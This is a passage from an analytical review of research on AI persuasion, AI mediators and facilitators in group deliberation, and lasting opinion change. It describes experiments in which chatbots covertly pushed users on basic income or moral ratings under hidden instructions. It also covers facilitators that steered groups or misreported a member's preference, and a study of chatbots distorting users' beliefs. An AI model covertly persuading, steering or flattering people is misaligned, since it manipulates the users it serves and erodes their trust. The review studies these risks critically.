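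The test has to include false claims, because someone who becomes more inclined to agree with everything will also agree with more true claims. Suppose a person's average agreement with true claims rises from 4.5 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale, while agreement with false ones falls from 3.5 to 3.1. The difference between the averages grows from 1.0 to 2.1, so the person has become better at telling them apart. If both averages had risen by 0.7, the difference would have stayed at 1.0.

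The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found that belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell as much when people used chatbots as when they used search engines. This held for all four topics, and even when the chatbots were instructed to be more persuasive.

These gains are compatible with the trade-off Hackenburg and colleagues found between persuasion and accuracy. A less accurate model can still be informative, and 81% of the claims they checked were accurate overall. The participants in Luettgau and colleagues' trials were also looking for information, so they may have asked for evidence that a persuader would have left out.

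In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz for a reward while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a right or wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans in both cases, raising people's accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowering it when it argued for wrong ones. Measuring only how often people took Claude's advice would not have shown whether their accuracy rose or fell.

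### From the laboratory to everyday use

In most of these experiments, participants discuss a topic the researchers chose, and they usually have a reason to pay attention. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when people choose their own topics. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and four weeks to get used to it before it began covertly trying to persuade some of them about basic income. The chatbot was told to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally. After eight weeks, the effect was about a tenth as large as that of one overt conversation (0.034 against 0.36 SD).

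The chatbot argued against each person's first answers, so regression to the mean would move both supporters and opponents towards its side even if its arguments had no effect. Comparing participants with a control group scored in the same way corrects for this.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade anyone, because it raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, a third of the people in the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which brought that share to 60%.

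To estimate the effect on people whom the campaign reached, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who heard the assigned argument. Among those who completed the final survey, that increase was 51 percentage points:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

This assumes that the hidden instructions affected people only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. Even then, the effect was about a fifth as large as that of the overt conversation, so lack of exposure explains only part of the difference.

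When the chatbot did raise basic income in covert conversations, it also said much less about it. The sentences mentioning the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in overt conversations. A few more mentions didn't seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for raising the policy later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further.

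Timing probably also matters. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, whereas a covert mention could have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert campaign's estimated effect was 0.099 SD. That estimate is less reliable because the researchers selected these people by what they did during the experiment. But an earlier test on the same platform also suggests that effects fade over time. When participants had to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, their attitudes moved by 0.168 SD, and the effect was 0.101 SD three weeks later.

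People in the covert persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that the platform was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could tell its chatbot to argue more often or more forcefully, but users and outside auditors would then be more likely to notice.

These results come from one fairly obscure policy and a deliberately restrained instruction. A company could also train a model to persuade, which might work better than an instruction. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues paid people to use the chatbot and chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue.

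Some people do raise political topics with chatbots themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. But a small share of conversations can involve a sizeable share of people. Luettgau and colleagues found that in the week before the 2024 election, 13% of eligible UK voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. A laboratory conversation is a better model for someone who asks how to vote and keeps asking questions than for someone who hears about basic income while planning a budget.

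The size of an effect is also weak evidence of whether the influence was fair. The covert campaign barely moved opinion, but it hid its purpose from people who thought they were using an ordinary assistant. The overt conversation moved opinion ten times as far, but participants rated that chatbot much more likely to be trying to persuade them than one that chatted about autumn, so they at least had a chance to allow for its bias.

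### Movement and better judgment

Many of the most striking results show only that people changed their views or behavior as the persuader wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI beat champion debaters, and in their fourth experiment it raised donations to Save the Children by an average of 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7p for professional canvassers. These results don't show whether people understood the policies or the charity any better, and neither do the effects that Velez and colleagues report.

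The findings on conspiracy theories, political knowledge and the quiz are more informative about judgment, because each compares people's answers with the truth. Corrections also help show whether a belief depends on the claims that are supposed to support it. These results favour models that are required to be accurate, but they don't suggest that people can reliably protect themselves from a model without that requirement.

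On a question like basic income, these tests can reach beliefs about facts, such as the cost, but not a change in values.

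## AI mediators and facilitators in groups

Most studies of AI in group deliberation rely on one or more of three measures: whether members end up agreeing, whether they endorse a joint statement, and whether they liked the process. All three can rise without anyone's judgment improving. A few studies use a task with a correct answer, which allows a firmer test of whether judgment improved.

### How the Habermas Machine works

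The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. It works like a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes something they might all accept. Unlike Stanford's automated moderator, which manages a live conversation, it keeps the members apart. Groups of about five considered three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question went through six steps:

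1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and shows the group the leading candidates. The members then rank these themselves, and their real rankings decide the winner.
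5. Each member writes a private critique of the winning statement.
6. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and selects among them in the same way. The members rank the revisions, then choose between the best revision and the first winner.

The researchers trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings, so the whole system is optimized for approval. Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 paper on AI mediation that the predicted rankings and simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

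### Better than a human mediator?

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The other members saw one statement from the human mediator and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

The machine's lead was modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. They had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they could not revise their statements after hearing critiques. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, though its lead in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

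Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the machine's statements to be clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. So a group can prefer a statement that represents its members no more faithfully than the alternative.

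The evidence that critiques helped is stronger. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases, but people may simply favour something they have worked on. In a further experiment, members of 50 groups all wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They ranked that version's statements higher. Since they had put in the same effort either way, the content of their critiques must have made the difference.

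### Measuring agreement within a group

Before and after the session, the participants rated their agreement with a position on each question, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers then calculated

group agreement = | % who agree − % who disagree |.

If 80% of a group agree that taxes are too high and 20% disagree, the score is 60 points. For a group of five, the possible scores include these:

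| Agree | Disagree | Neutral | Group agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main samples. When everyone takes a side, one person switching to the majority adds 40 points, so a rise of 8 points is equivalent to one person switching in one out of every five groups. In the first sample, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

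In a comparison sample of 75 groups, members rated one another's written opinions instead of statements from the machine. Agreement within these groups hardly changed (−0.5 points), and the difference between the two procedures was statistically significant. Seeing other people's views was therefore not enough to increase agreement. But reading a few paragraphs by strangers is very different from talking to them, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a live discussion.

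Whether the mediator is an AI system or a human may not matter much. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Tessler and colleagues suggest that private mediation itself may produce the convergence.

The score can also stay the same when opinions change a lot. If a group goes from four in favour and one against to one in favour and four against, at least three people have changed sides, but group agreement is 60 points both times. The score also doesn't change if five people who strongly agreed now only somewhat agree.

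### What endorsement shows

People can endorse a statement because it expresses their view, because it fairly records a disagreement, or because it is too vague to object to. Tessler and colleagues accept that the second can happen and think such a statement can still be useful, since a group may agree on what it disagrees about. A vague statement is harder to defend. For example, supporters and opponents of votes at 16 could both endorse "Young people have a stake in the country's future, and any change to the voting age needs careful preparation," so a government would learn nothing from it.

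Researchers could test for vagueness by asking each member what the statement implies for a particular decision, such as a bill to lower the voting age next year. If members who endorse the same statement give opposite answers, they have agreed on little more than its wording.

Participants' own accounts are also inconclusive. In 66.6% of cases, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. But in 60.3% of cases they said their view had not changed, and in only 30.1% did they say it had moved closer to the group's. So in at least a quarter of cases, participants preferred the group statement but reported no change of view. The machine may have expressed what they already thought better than they had. Their views may also have shifted without their noticing, which neither answer rules out.

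### Why groups converged

Opinion tended to move towards the side that started with more support. Depending on the sample, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of cases and the minority in 20% to 26%. The majority may have had better reasons, or members may have learned which way the group leaned and followed it.

Tessler and colleagues tested for a simple form of this second effect by checking whether members moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw leaned that way. They found no significant relationship. This makes repetition a less likely explanation, but someone who wants to fit in may need only one statement to see where the group stands.

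The researchers also checked whether the machine ignored minorities. They used a language model to place each opinion and group statement on a line from disagreement to agreement, then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the statement:

statement = *w* × average minority opinion + (1 − *w*) × average majority opinion.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so critiques seem to have moved the wording towards the minority. If the minority's average is −1 and the majority's is 1, this increase in weight moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28.

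This is good evidence that the machine didn't simply write down the majority's position, but weaker evidence that the final statement kept the minority's reasons. Suppose someone opposes votes at 16 because teachers might pressure their pupils. A more cautious statement would move towards this person's side of the line even if it never mentioned teachers. A researcher could list the objections in the critiques and check whether each one appears in the final statement.

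A representative sample of 200 people used the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly, which met for three weekly sessions. Every group considered the same nine issues, and there was some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

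Groups might move in the same direction because they discovered the same good reasons, or because the AI mediator gave them the same slant. Tessler and colleagues checked for slant by testing whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side also moved further towards agreement, and found no significant link. But this test relies on differences between groups, so it would miss a slant that tilted every group's statements by the same amount, even if that slant moved all the groups together.

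All the groups in the assembly used the machine, so the assembly offers no comparison with other kinds of mediation. Having groups with human mediators consider the same nine issues would help show whether the machine affected the direction of change. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. Participants could learn from one another, but if they all shared a mistake about prisons, nothing in the procedure would correct it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts and may produce an ill-informed statement from ill-informed opinions.

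### The voting rule behind the statement

People may also endorse a statement because they think a computer chose it objectively. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this concern in a May 2025 letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argued that participants' trust might come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their point that different voting procedures can produce "very different collective choices from the same inputs".

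A small example shows how. Suppose statement A says the voting age should fall to 16 now, B proposes a trial in local elections, and C says it should stay at 18. Five members rank them as follows:

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | C | A |

One common rule eliminates the statement with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. This eliminates B, its supporter's vote goes to C, and C wins by three to two. Another rule compares the statements in pairs, and B wins because it beats both A and C by three to two. Both rules give every member an equal vote, but the first chooses one side's statement while the second chooses a compromise. The Schulze method, which the 2026 paper gives as an example of how the machine can count votes, would choose B.

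The simulated election also depends on the predictions. If the second model wrongly predicted that the last member would rank A first and B second, A would win. Members later rank the leading statements themselves, but they can't vote for a statement that the simulation has discarded. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

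To test whether the machine's apparent objectivity affects endorsement, researchers could explain the voting rule to half the participants, including a case where another rule would produce a different result. If endorsement fell sharply after this explanation, it would have depended partly on a false impression of how the machine works.

### Agreement without argument

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the whole procedure. Participants contribute four times, twice by writing and twice by judging statements, always alone. They can't ask another member what an opinion means, defend their own view or answer an objection. Palomo Hernández concludes that the design rules out deliberation. In his view, it takes people's preferences as given and finds the wording with the most support, whereas deliberation should help people decide what to prefer.

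He also argues that the machine treats agreement as necessary, because it has failed if the group doesn't agree. In Habermas's own theory, people should argue with a willingness to agree, but they may still end up disagreeing. According to a blog post, *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), Habermas made a similar complaint in a newspaper article, where he said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory.

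The first objection seems partly right. Members do encounter one another's reasons, because the group statement draws on everyone's opinions and their critiques change it. But nobody has to reply to a critique, so a member can finish the process without defending a weak argument. If one member writes that 16-year-olds are too easily influenced, the machine may soften the statement without anyone considering whether the claim is true or whether it applies equally to older voters.

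Despite this objection, private participation protects people from some of the social pressure that may affect face-to-face groups, and it gives a shy member as much time to write as a confident one. An experiment could give groups the same opinions and statements, but let half of them discuss the first statement before writing critiques. If members of those groups could afterwards state the other side's best argument more accurately than members of the other groups, the discussion would have added an understanding of opposing views that private mediation lacks.

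The second objection is harder to settle. A group statement can record a disagreement instead of presenting one shared position. But the machine's training rewards statements that people endorse, and people may not like being told that their differences can't be resolved. Researchers could test it on groups with known, irreconcilable positions and count how often the final statement describes them as irreconcilable.

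According to a critique in Communications of the ACM, the study measured agreement and endorsement but not respect, trust or empathy between participants. Private mediation may do little to build these, a limitation acknowledged in the 2026 paper. One sign of good deliberation mentioned in that paper is the consistency of a group's reasoning, which the DRI measures.

An AI system can also aim to broaden the range of arguments in a discussion rather than produce agreement. Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, reports two preregistered experiments with a bot that followed a chatroom discussion, identified missing arguments and introduced them. The bot significantly widened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI system. This goal is close to Fishkin's condition that deliberation should be comprehensive, and it doesn't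 count disagreement as failure. But a group can ignore an argument after someone mentions it, so researchers would also need to check whether anyone responded.

### Mediating among thousands

Much of the interest in AI mediation comes from the hope of including far more people. A human can summarize five opinions reasonably well, but not a thousand. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a system trained to win people's endorsement might give very large groups short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions included any that nobody had expressed.

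One proposal is to work in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, each with its own statement. The system would then group the tables into ten clusters, look for common ground within each cluster, and finally look for common ground among the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to trace.

Working in stages could create a new problem for minorities. A view held by 100 of the 1,000 residents might have only one supporter at each table. If every table's statement left out that view, the final statement would omit it too. Organisers could guard against this by collecting the objections that tables left out and checking whether the same one kept appearing.

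### A facilitator in the conversation

Palomo Hernández's main objection does not apply to live facilitators, because the group members talk to one another. Parisi and colleagues studied live facilitators in the two charity experiments mentioned earlier, with 204 and 675 participants. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities. The first experiment compared facilitators based on three models. The second used one model and compared a facilitator that summarised the discussion, one that looked for problems such as hasty agreement, and no facilitator.

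Each member gave a percentage split before and after the discussion. The researchers measured consensus with Krippendorff's α, which compares disagreement about each charity with the variation among all the group's answers:

α = 1 − (average squared difference between members on the same charity / average squared difference between all pairs of answers).

They converted this to a score from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, the score rose by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the other one. These differences were not significant. There was little room for improvement, because more than half the groups without a facilitator already reached a perfect score. Groups that agreed more also had more influence over how $7,200 in real donations was divided, which gave everyone a reason to agree.

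The score can also mislead. Here are two made-up groups:

| | First member | Second member | Third member | Consensus score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 80 / 10 / 10 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 70 / 10 / 20 | 97 |
| Group 2 | 35 / 33 / 32 | 33 / 32 / 35 | 32 / 35 / 33 | 0 |

The members of Group 2 are never more than 3 percentage points apart on any charity, yet get the lowest possible score. They all want a nearly equal split, so their answers vary little overall, and small differences between members look large by comparison. Parisi and colleagues also tried measures based on the distance between members' answers, which avoid this problem, and again found only small differences between the conditions.

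### Steering and satisfaction

The allocations changed even though consensus didn't. The facilitator that looked for problems reduced the share going to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, the shift mentioned earlier, and the summarising facilitator reduced it by 3.8 points. These were exploratory comparisons across nine charities, but both reductions (*p* < 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for testing all nine with both facilitators.

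Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators steered groups by repeating members' proposals, which gave unusual ones more prominence. In one transcript from the first experiment, a member suggested giving half the money to each of two animal charities and nothing to orphans, but offered to change. Another had first proposed 20% for orphans. The facilitator restated both proposals and asked whether anyone wanted to keep some money for orphans. After the second member said that 50/50/0 would also be fine, the facilitator presented that split as the group's proposal, and everyone accepted. The members clearly preferred animals, so it is hard to say what they would have chosen without the facilitator. The researchers' explanation would be easier to test if the facilitator repeated a randomly chosen member's proposal in each group.

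Facilitators can also misreport what people want. In another transcript, a member wanted 20% for a rainforest charity, 40% for children and 40% for Sudan. The member later wrote "40-40-20", and the facilitator took the first 40 as the rainforest's share. The member then added that the rainforest should get 20, but the facilitator still used 40 in its next average. It proposed 21% for the rainforest and 45% for Sudan, when the correct figures were about 14% and 52%. Time ran out four seconds later, so the mistake probably did little harm. In a longer meeting, the group might have accepted the wrong figures as neutral arithmetic.

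The facilitators may have had more influence because they wrote so much of the conversation. In the first experiment, the facilitator based on Google's Gemini wrote an average of 539 words in five minutes, while the three people together wrote 116.

Parisi and colleagues found that people can prefer a facilitator that influences their decision, which is worrying. They also say that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where facilitators steered the outcome, which would make trust a poor safeguard. But the surveys contained no question about trust, and the answers to related questions don't support the claim. After each round, average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with either facilitator or with none, and people felt slightly more heard without one (4.5 against 4.4).

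It also doesn't show that the facilitators made the allocations worse. A facilitator might have reduced support for one charity by helping members notice a good reason to fund another. The transcripts could help show whether this happened, but there is no list of correct allocations to check the results against.

### When the task has a correct answer

Córdova and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a hiring problem of the kind psychologists call a hidden profile. There were three candidates with ten attributes each. Each group member saw only six of a candidate's attributes, four that everyone saw and two that nobody else did. The instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Suppose the best candidate has seven exceptional ratings and a rival has five. A member who sees three of the seven and four of the five will prefer the rival until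 the others share what they know.

Researchers can find the right answer by counting because they know all the ratings and everyone accepts the same standard before the discussion. Nobody could choose between cleaning the oceans and housing orphans this way.

The experiment compared no facilitator with two kinds of LLM facilitator, one that messaged the whole group and one that messaged each member privately. Each condition had 46 groups. All three members chose correctly in 26 groups with the shared facilitator, 26 with the private one and 15 with neither, which gives the rates of 56.5% and 32.6% reported earlier. The odds of success with either facilitator were about 2.7 times the odds without one ((26/20) / (15/31)).

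Because the facilitators didn't know the ratings, they must have changed how the groups worked. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with the private facilitator revealed 1.9, not significantly more than groups without a facilitator, so better sharing of facts may not explain the whole improvement.

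Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers defined success. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously. If ten groups each had two members with the right answer and one holdout, a facilitator that merely persuaded the holdouts to go along would raise the success rate from 0% to 100%, although the majority was right from the start. To separate accuracy from agreement, it would help to know the share of individuals who chose correctly and the number of groups that unanimously chose the wrong candidate.

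Participants' satisfaction was again a poor guide to how accurately they decided. They rated the shared facilitator significantly higher than the private one on seven of eight questions, including how much it felt like a collaborator, but the two led to the same number of correct decisions.

These results may not carry over to other settings. Córdova and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM facilitation led groups to share more information but did not reliably make them more accurate. They also leave open whether their facilitators would help when no correct answer exists.

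Researchers could bring part of the accuracy test into a discussion of a policy such as basic income by giving each member different facts about its cost and effects, then checking afterwards whether everyone knew the facts that mattered to the decision. They could also ask members beforehand how much weight they give to cost, fairness and other aims, and see whether their choices fit those weights once they know all the facts. This would show whether members had applied their priorities well, but not whether those priorities were right.

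### The Turku experiment

*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment in Finland in which students discuss how their university should use AI, a question in which they have a real stake. The experiment varies whether AI helps the students learn about the topic and whether it helps integrate their viewpoints, giving four combinations. The planned outcomes include knowledge, attitudes, trust and the perceived quality of the discussion.

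Crossing the two uses shows whether one changes the effect of the other. Suppose knowledge scores rise by 10 points without AI, 16 with AI for learning, 11 with AI for integrating views and 13 with both. AI for learning would then add 6 points on its own but only 2 when AI also integrated the group's views, perhaps because students engage less with the material when they expect a system to combine their opinions for them.

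The discussions took place in April 2026. According to the University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students expressed interest in the Student Compass study*, 470 students took part in 86 groups. Each group had two hours to agree on three recommendations. Trained facilitators led the groups, and AI agents and the university's AI experts also supported some of them.

The conference abstract gives no results. In the University of Turku's *Clear guidelines and training on the use of AI*, Jäske says the students were very satisfied with the process. This covers participants in general, so we can't tell from it what the AI agents contributed. Comparing the randomly assigned groups, especially on knowledge, will be more informative.

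## Persistence, regret and later endorsement

Most studies of AI and opinion take their final measurement within minutes of the conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026) covers a longer period, with a dataset of conversations in which people discussed the same topic with a chatbot over four weeks. A month later, a researcher can ask the woman how she now rates basic income, whether she stands by her change of view, and whether she accepts how it came about once she knows what the chatbot was doing.

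### How often people change their answers anyway

Even the first of these questions needs a baseline, because people give different answers to the same moral question on different days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured this in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), without anyone trying to persuade the participants. People chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, based on eight facts about each, such as their years on the waiting list and their number of dependants. They completed up to five sessions of 60 choices, on average about two days apart. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, in different layouts to make people less likely to remember their answers.

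The analysis covered 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they gave an answer other than their own most common one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient.

A before-and-after survey could record even more switching than this. Suppose someone picks patient A 80% of the time and patient B 20% of the time, at random. If she answers twice, her answers will differ (A then B, or B then A) 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If some people give their usual answer more consistently than others, but the average is still 80%, the figure will be between 20% and 32%. In the finding mentioned earlier, more than 30% of participants reversed a moral judgment after an LLM argued against it. That result would be easier to interpret beside the reversal rate of people who answered twice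 without hearing an argument.

Random changes largely cancel out in the average of a big sample, but not in one person's answers. Suppose the woman's ratings of basic income would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points if she answered repeatedly and nothing happened in between. The difference between two such ratings has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.7, or about 1 point. Her move from 2 to 4 is twice that, and chance alone would produce a move at least that large, in either direction, about 1 time in 20. In a study of 1,000 people like her, about 50 would seem to have changed their minds strikingly. Asking each person several times before the conversation would show how much their answers normally vary.

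Consistent answers aren't necessarily better. In the kidney study, people who considered more of the facts were less consistent, as were people who took longer to decide, though to a lesser extent. Others came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish these explanations using only a record of choices, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

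### A moral change that lasted two weeks

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's influence on moral judgments lasts. Fifty-three people recruited through the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, rated eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

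In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and had hidden instructions to change the person's rating. It argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5, a stricter view if it was below 5, and one of the two at random if it was exactly 5. Its instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot talked about neutral subjects, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

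Forty-seven people rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later. Only 26 of them had talked with a chatbot that argued for a stricter view.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

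Teng and colleagues report effects of *d* = 1.58 just after the stricter conversations and 2.27 two weeks later, and of 0.83 and 1.05 for the lenient ones. They say the effects grew stronger, but the ratings at the two times did not differ significantly for either kind of conversation. The apparent growth also depends on how one calculates *d*. Dividing the average rise in strictness by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of ratings gives about 0.95 both times.

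Regression to the mean is a bigger problem, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. The steady average after neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, since high ratings could have fallen while low ones rose. Teng and colleagues split the neutral rounds by starting rating to check. Neither the high nor the low ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. But by the follow-up, the high ratings in the neutral rounds had fallen significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same.

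Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. It also means the gap between the persuaded ratings and comparable neutral ones had narrowed. Suppose the chatbot lowers a rating from 7.5 to 7.0 and it stays there, while a similar rating in a neutral round drifts from 7.5 to 7.2. The chatbot's effect has then shrunk from 0.5 points to 0.2. A better test would take persuaded and neutral ratings that started at the same level and compare how much they changed between the first rating and the follow-up. The shift towards strictness was larger, which makes a lasting effect more plausible, but that result comes from only 26 people.

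It is also uncertain whether participants noticed the influence. Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't, because participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. But someone can notice that a chatbot is pushing a view and still like the chatbot, and it is unclear what "convincing" means for a chat about cats and dogs. Asking participants which view they thought the chatbot was pushing would have been a more direct test.

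The chatbot had no clear lasting effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the person in each story. If someone really came to think that hitting the pupil was less wrong, we might expect them to want a lighter punishment. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality, and that psychologists treat punishment as a separate judgment. Alternatively, participants may have changed how they used the rating scale more than they changed their values.

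### Is a lasting change a better one?

Some lasting changes are probably improvements. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a reflective conversation with an AI system raised people's intellectual humility, their readiness to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was about 0.41 SD relative to a control group and had not shrunk two weeks later. The changes in moral ratings also appeared to last two weeks, but their direction depended only on which side of 5 a person had started. These two results would look much alike in a follow-up that measured only persistence.

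Persuasion on political issues fades faster. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. A change can fade whether the reasoning behind it was shallow or good. Suppose the woman moved to 4 because of an accurate cost estimate, and a month later she has forgotten the figure and is back at 2. The researcher could remind her of it and ask again. If she returns to 4, she had forgotten her reason without rejecting it. She might also have gone back to 2 because she had since read a strong argument against basic income, in which case the change faded because she kept thinking about the issue.

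Persistence helps to show how much an influence matters, because a harmful change that disappears overnight does less damage than one that lasts until an election. But it can't show whether the influence was good or bad. If the cost estimate was false and nobody corrected it, she might stay at 4 for years. Even the climate poll's effects on voting a year later are good news only if the deliberation was sound.

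### Regret in everyday conversations

Regret seems a better guide to this, since it includes the person's own judgment of the change. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for regret in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. A small model filtered out those with little relevance, and a larger one rated the remaining 110,000.

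The larger model rated how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions. Under its instructions, value judgments are at risk when someone hands them over to the AI system, for example by repeatedly asking whether they are a good person and accepting the answer. Conversations don't count if the AI system helps people work out what they value, offers several perspectives, or only agrees with values they have already expressed. Because of the last exclusion, a sycophantic chatbot could harden someone's moral views without the classifier recording any distortion of values.

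Severe potential for distortion was rare. The most common kind, concerning beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in some areas, appearing in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on society and culture.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual distortion. For value judgments, the classifier counted distortion only if the user had adopted a value from the conversation and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI system's influence. If the user had thought about the new view and felt it was truly their own, the change counted as moral learning. The classifier also excluded changes of values that followed from correcting a factual mistake, and regret about an action only because it had turned out badly.

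By these rules, the classifier found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018% and distorted value judgments in none. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the last figure as evidence that AI systems never distort people's values. The rules required the user to express regret in the same conversation, and someone who regrets a change a week later has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. The researchers also had no confirmed example of a distorted value judgment to test the classifier on, so they couldn't check that it would detect one.

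The results for beliefs are another reason for doubt. A belief can be plainly false, so the classifier could record a distorted belief even when the user showed no regret. In a group of about 50 such conversations, users had come to believe things like elaborate conspiracy theories, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. A classifier that required regret would have missed most of these cases. It could miss distorted values just as easily, and we have no list of correct values that would let us find them another way.

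Immediate approval is even less useful. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs.

When people did express regret, it often followed a bad result. Some users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then said things like "it wasn't me". Many of these messages led to rejection or conflict, so it's hard to know how many users would have found the words inauthentic if the reply had been warm. The woman might likewise regret supporting basic income after a trial of the policy fails, even if she had good reasons when she changed her mind.

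A transcript also doesn't show what someone valued beforehand or what they would have thought without the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, data from several conversations with the same person, and randomised trials to fill these gaps.

### Asking again after disclosure

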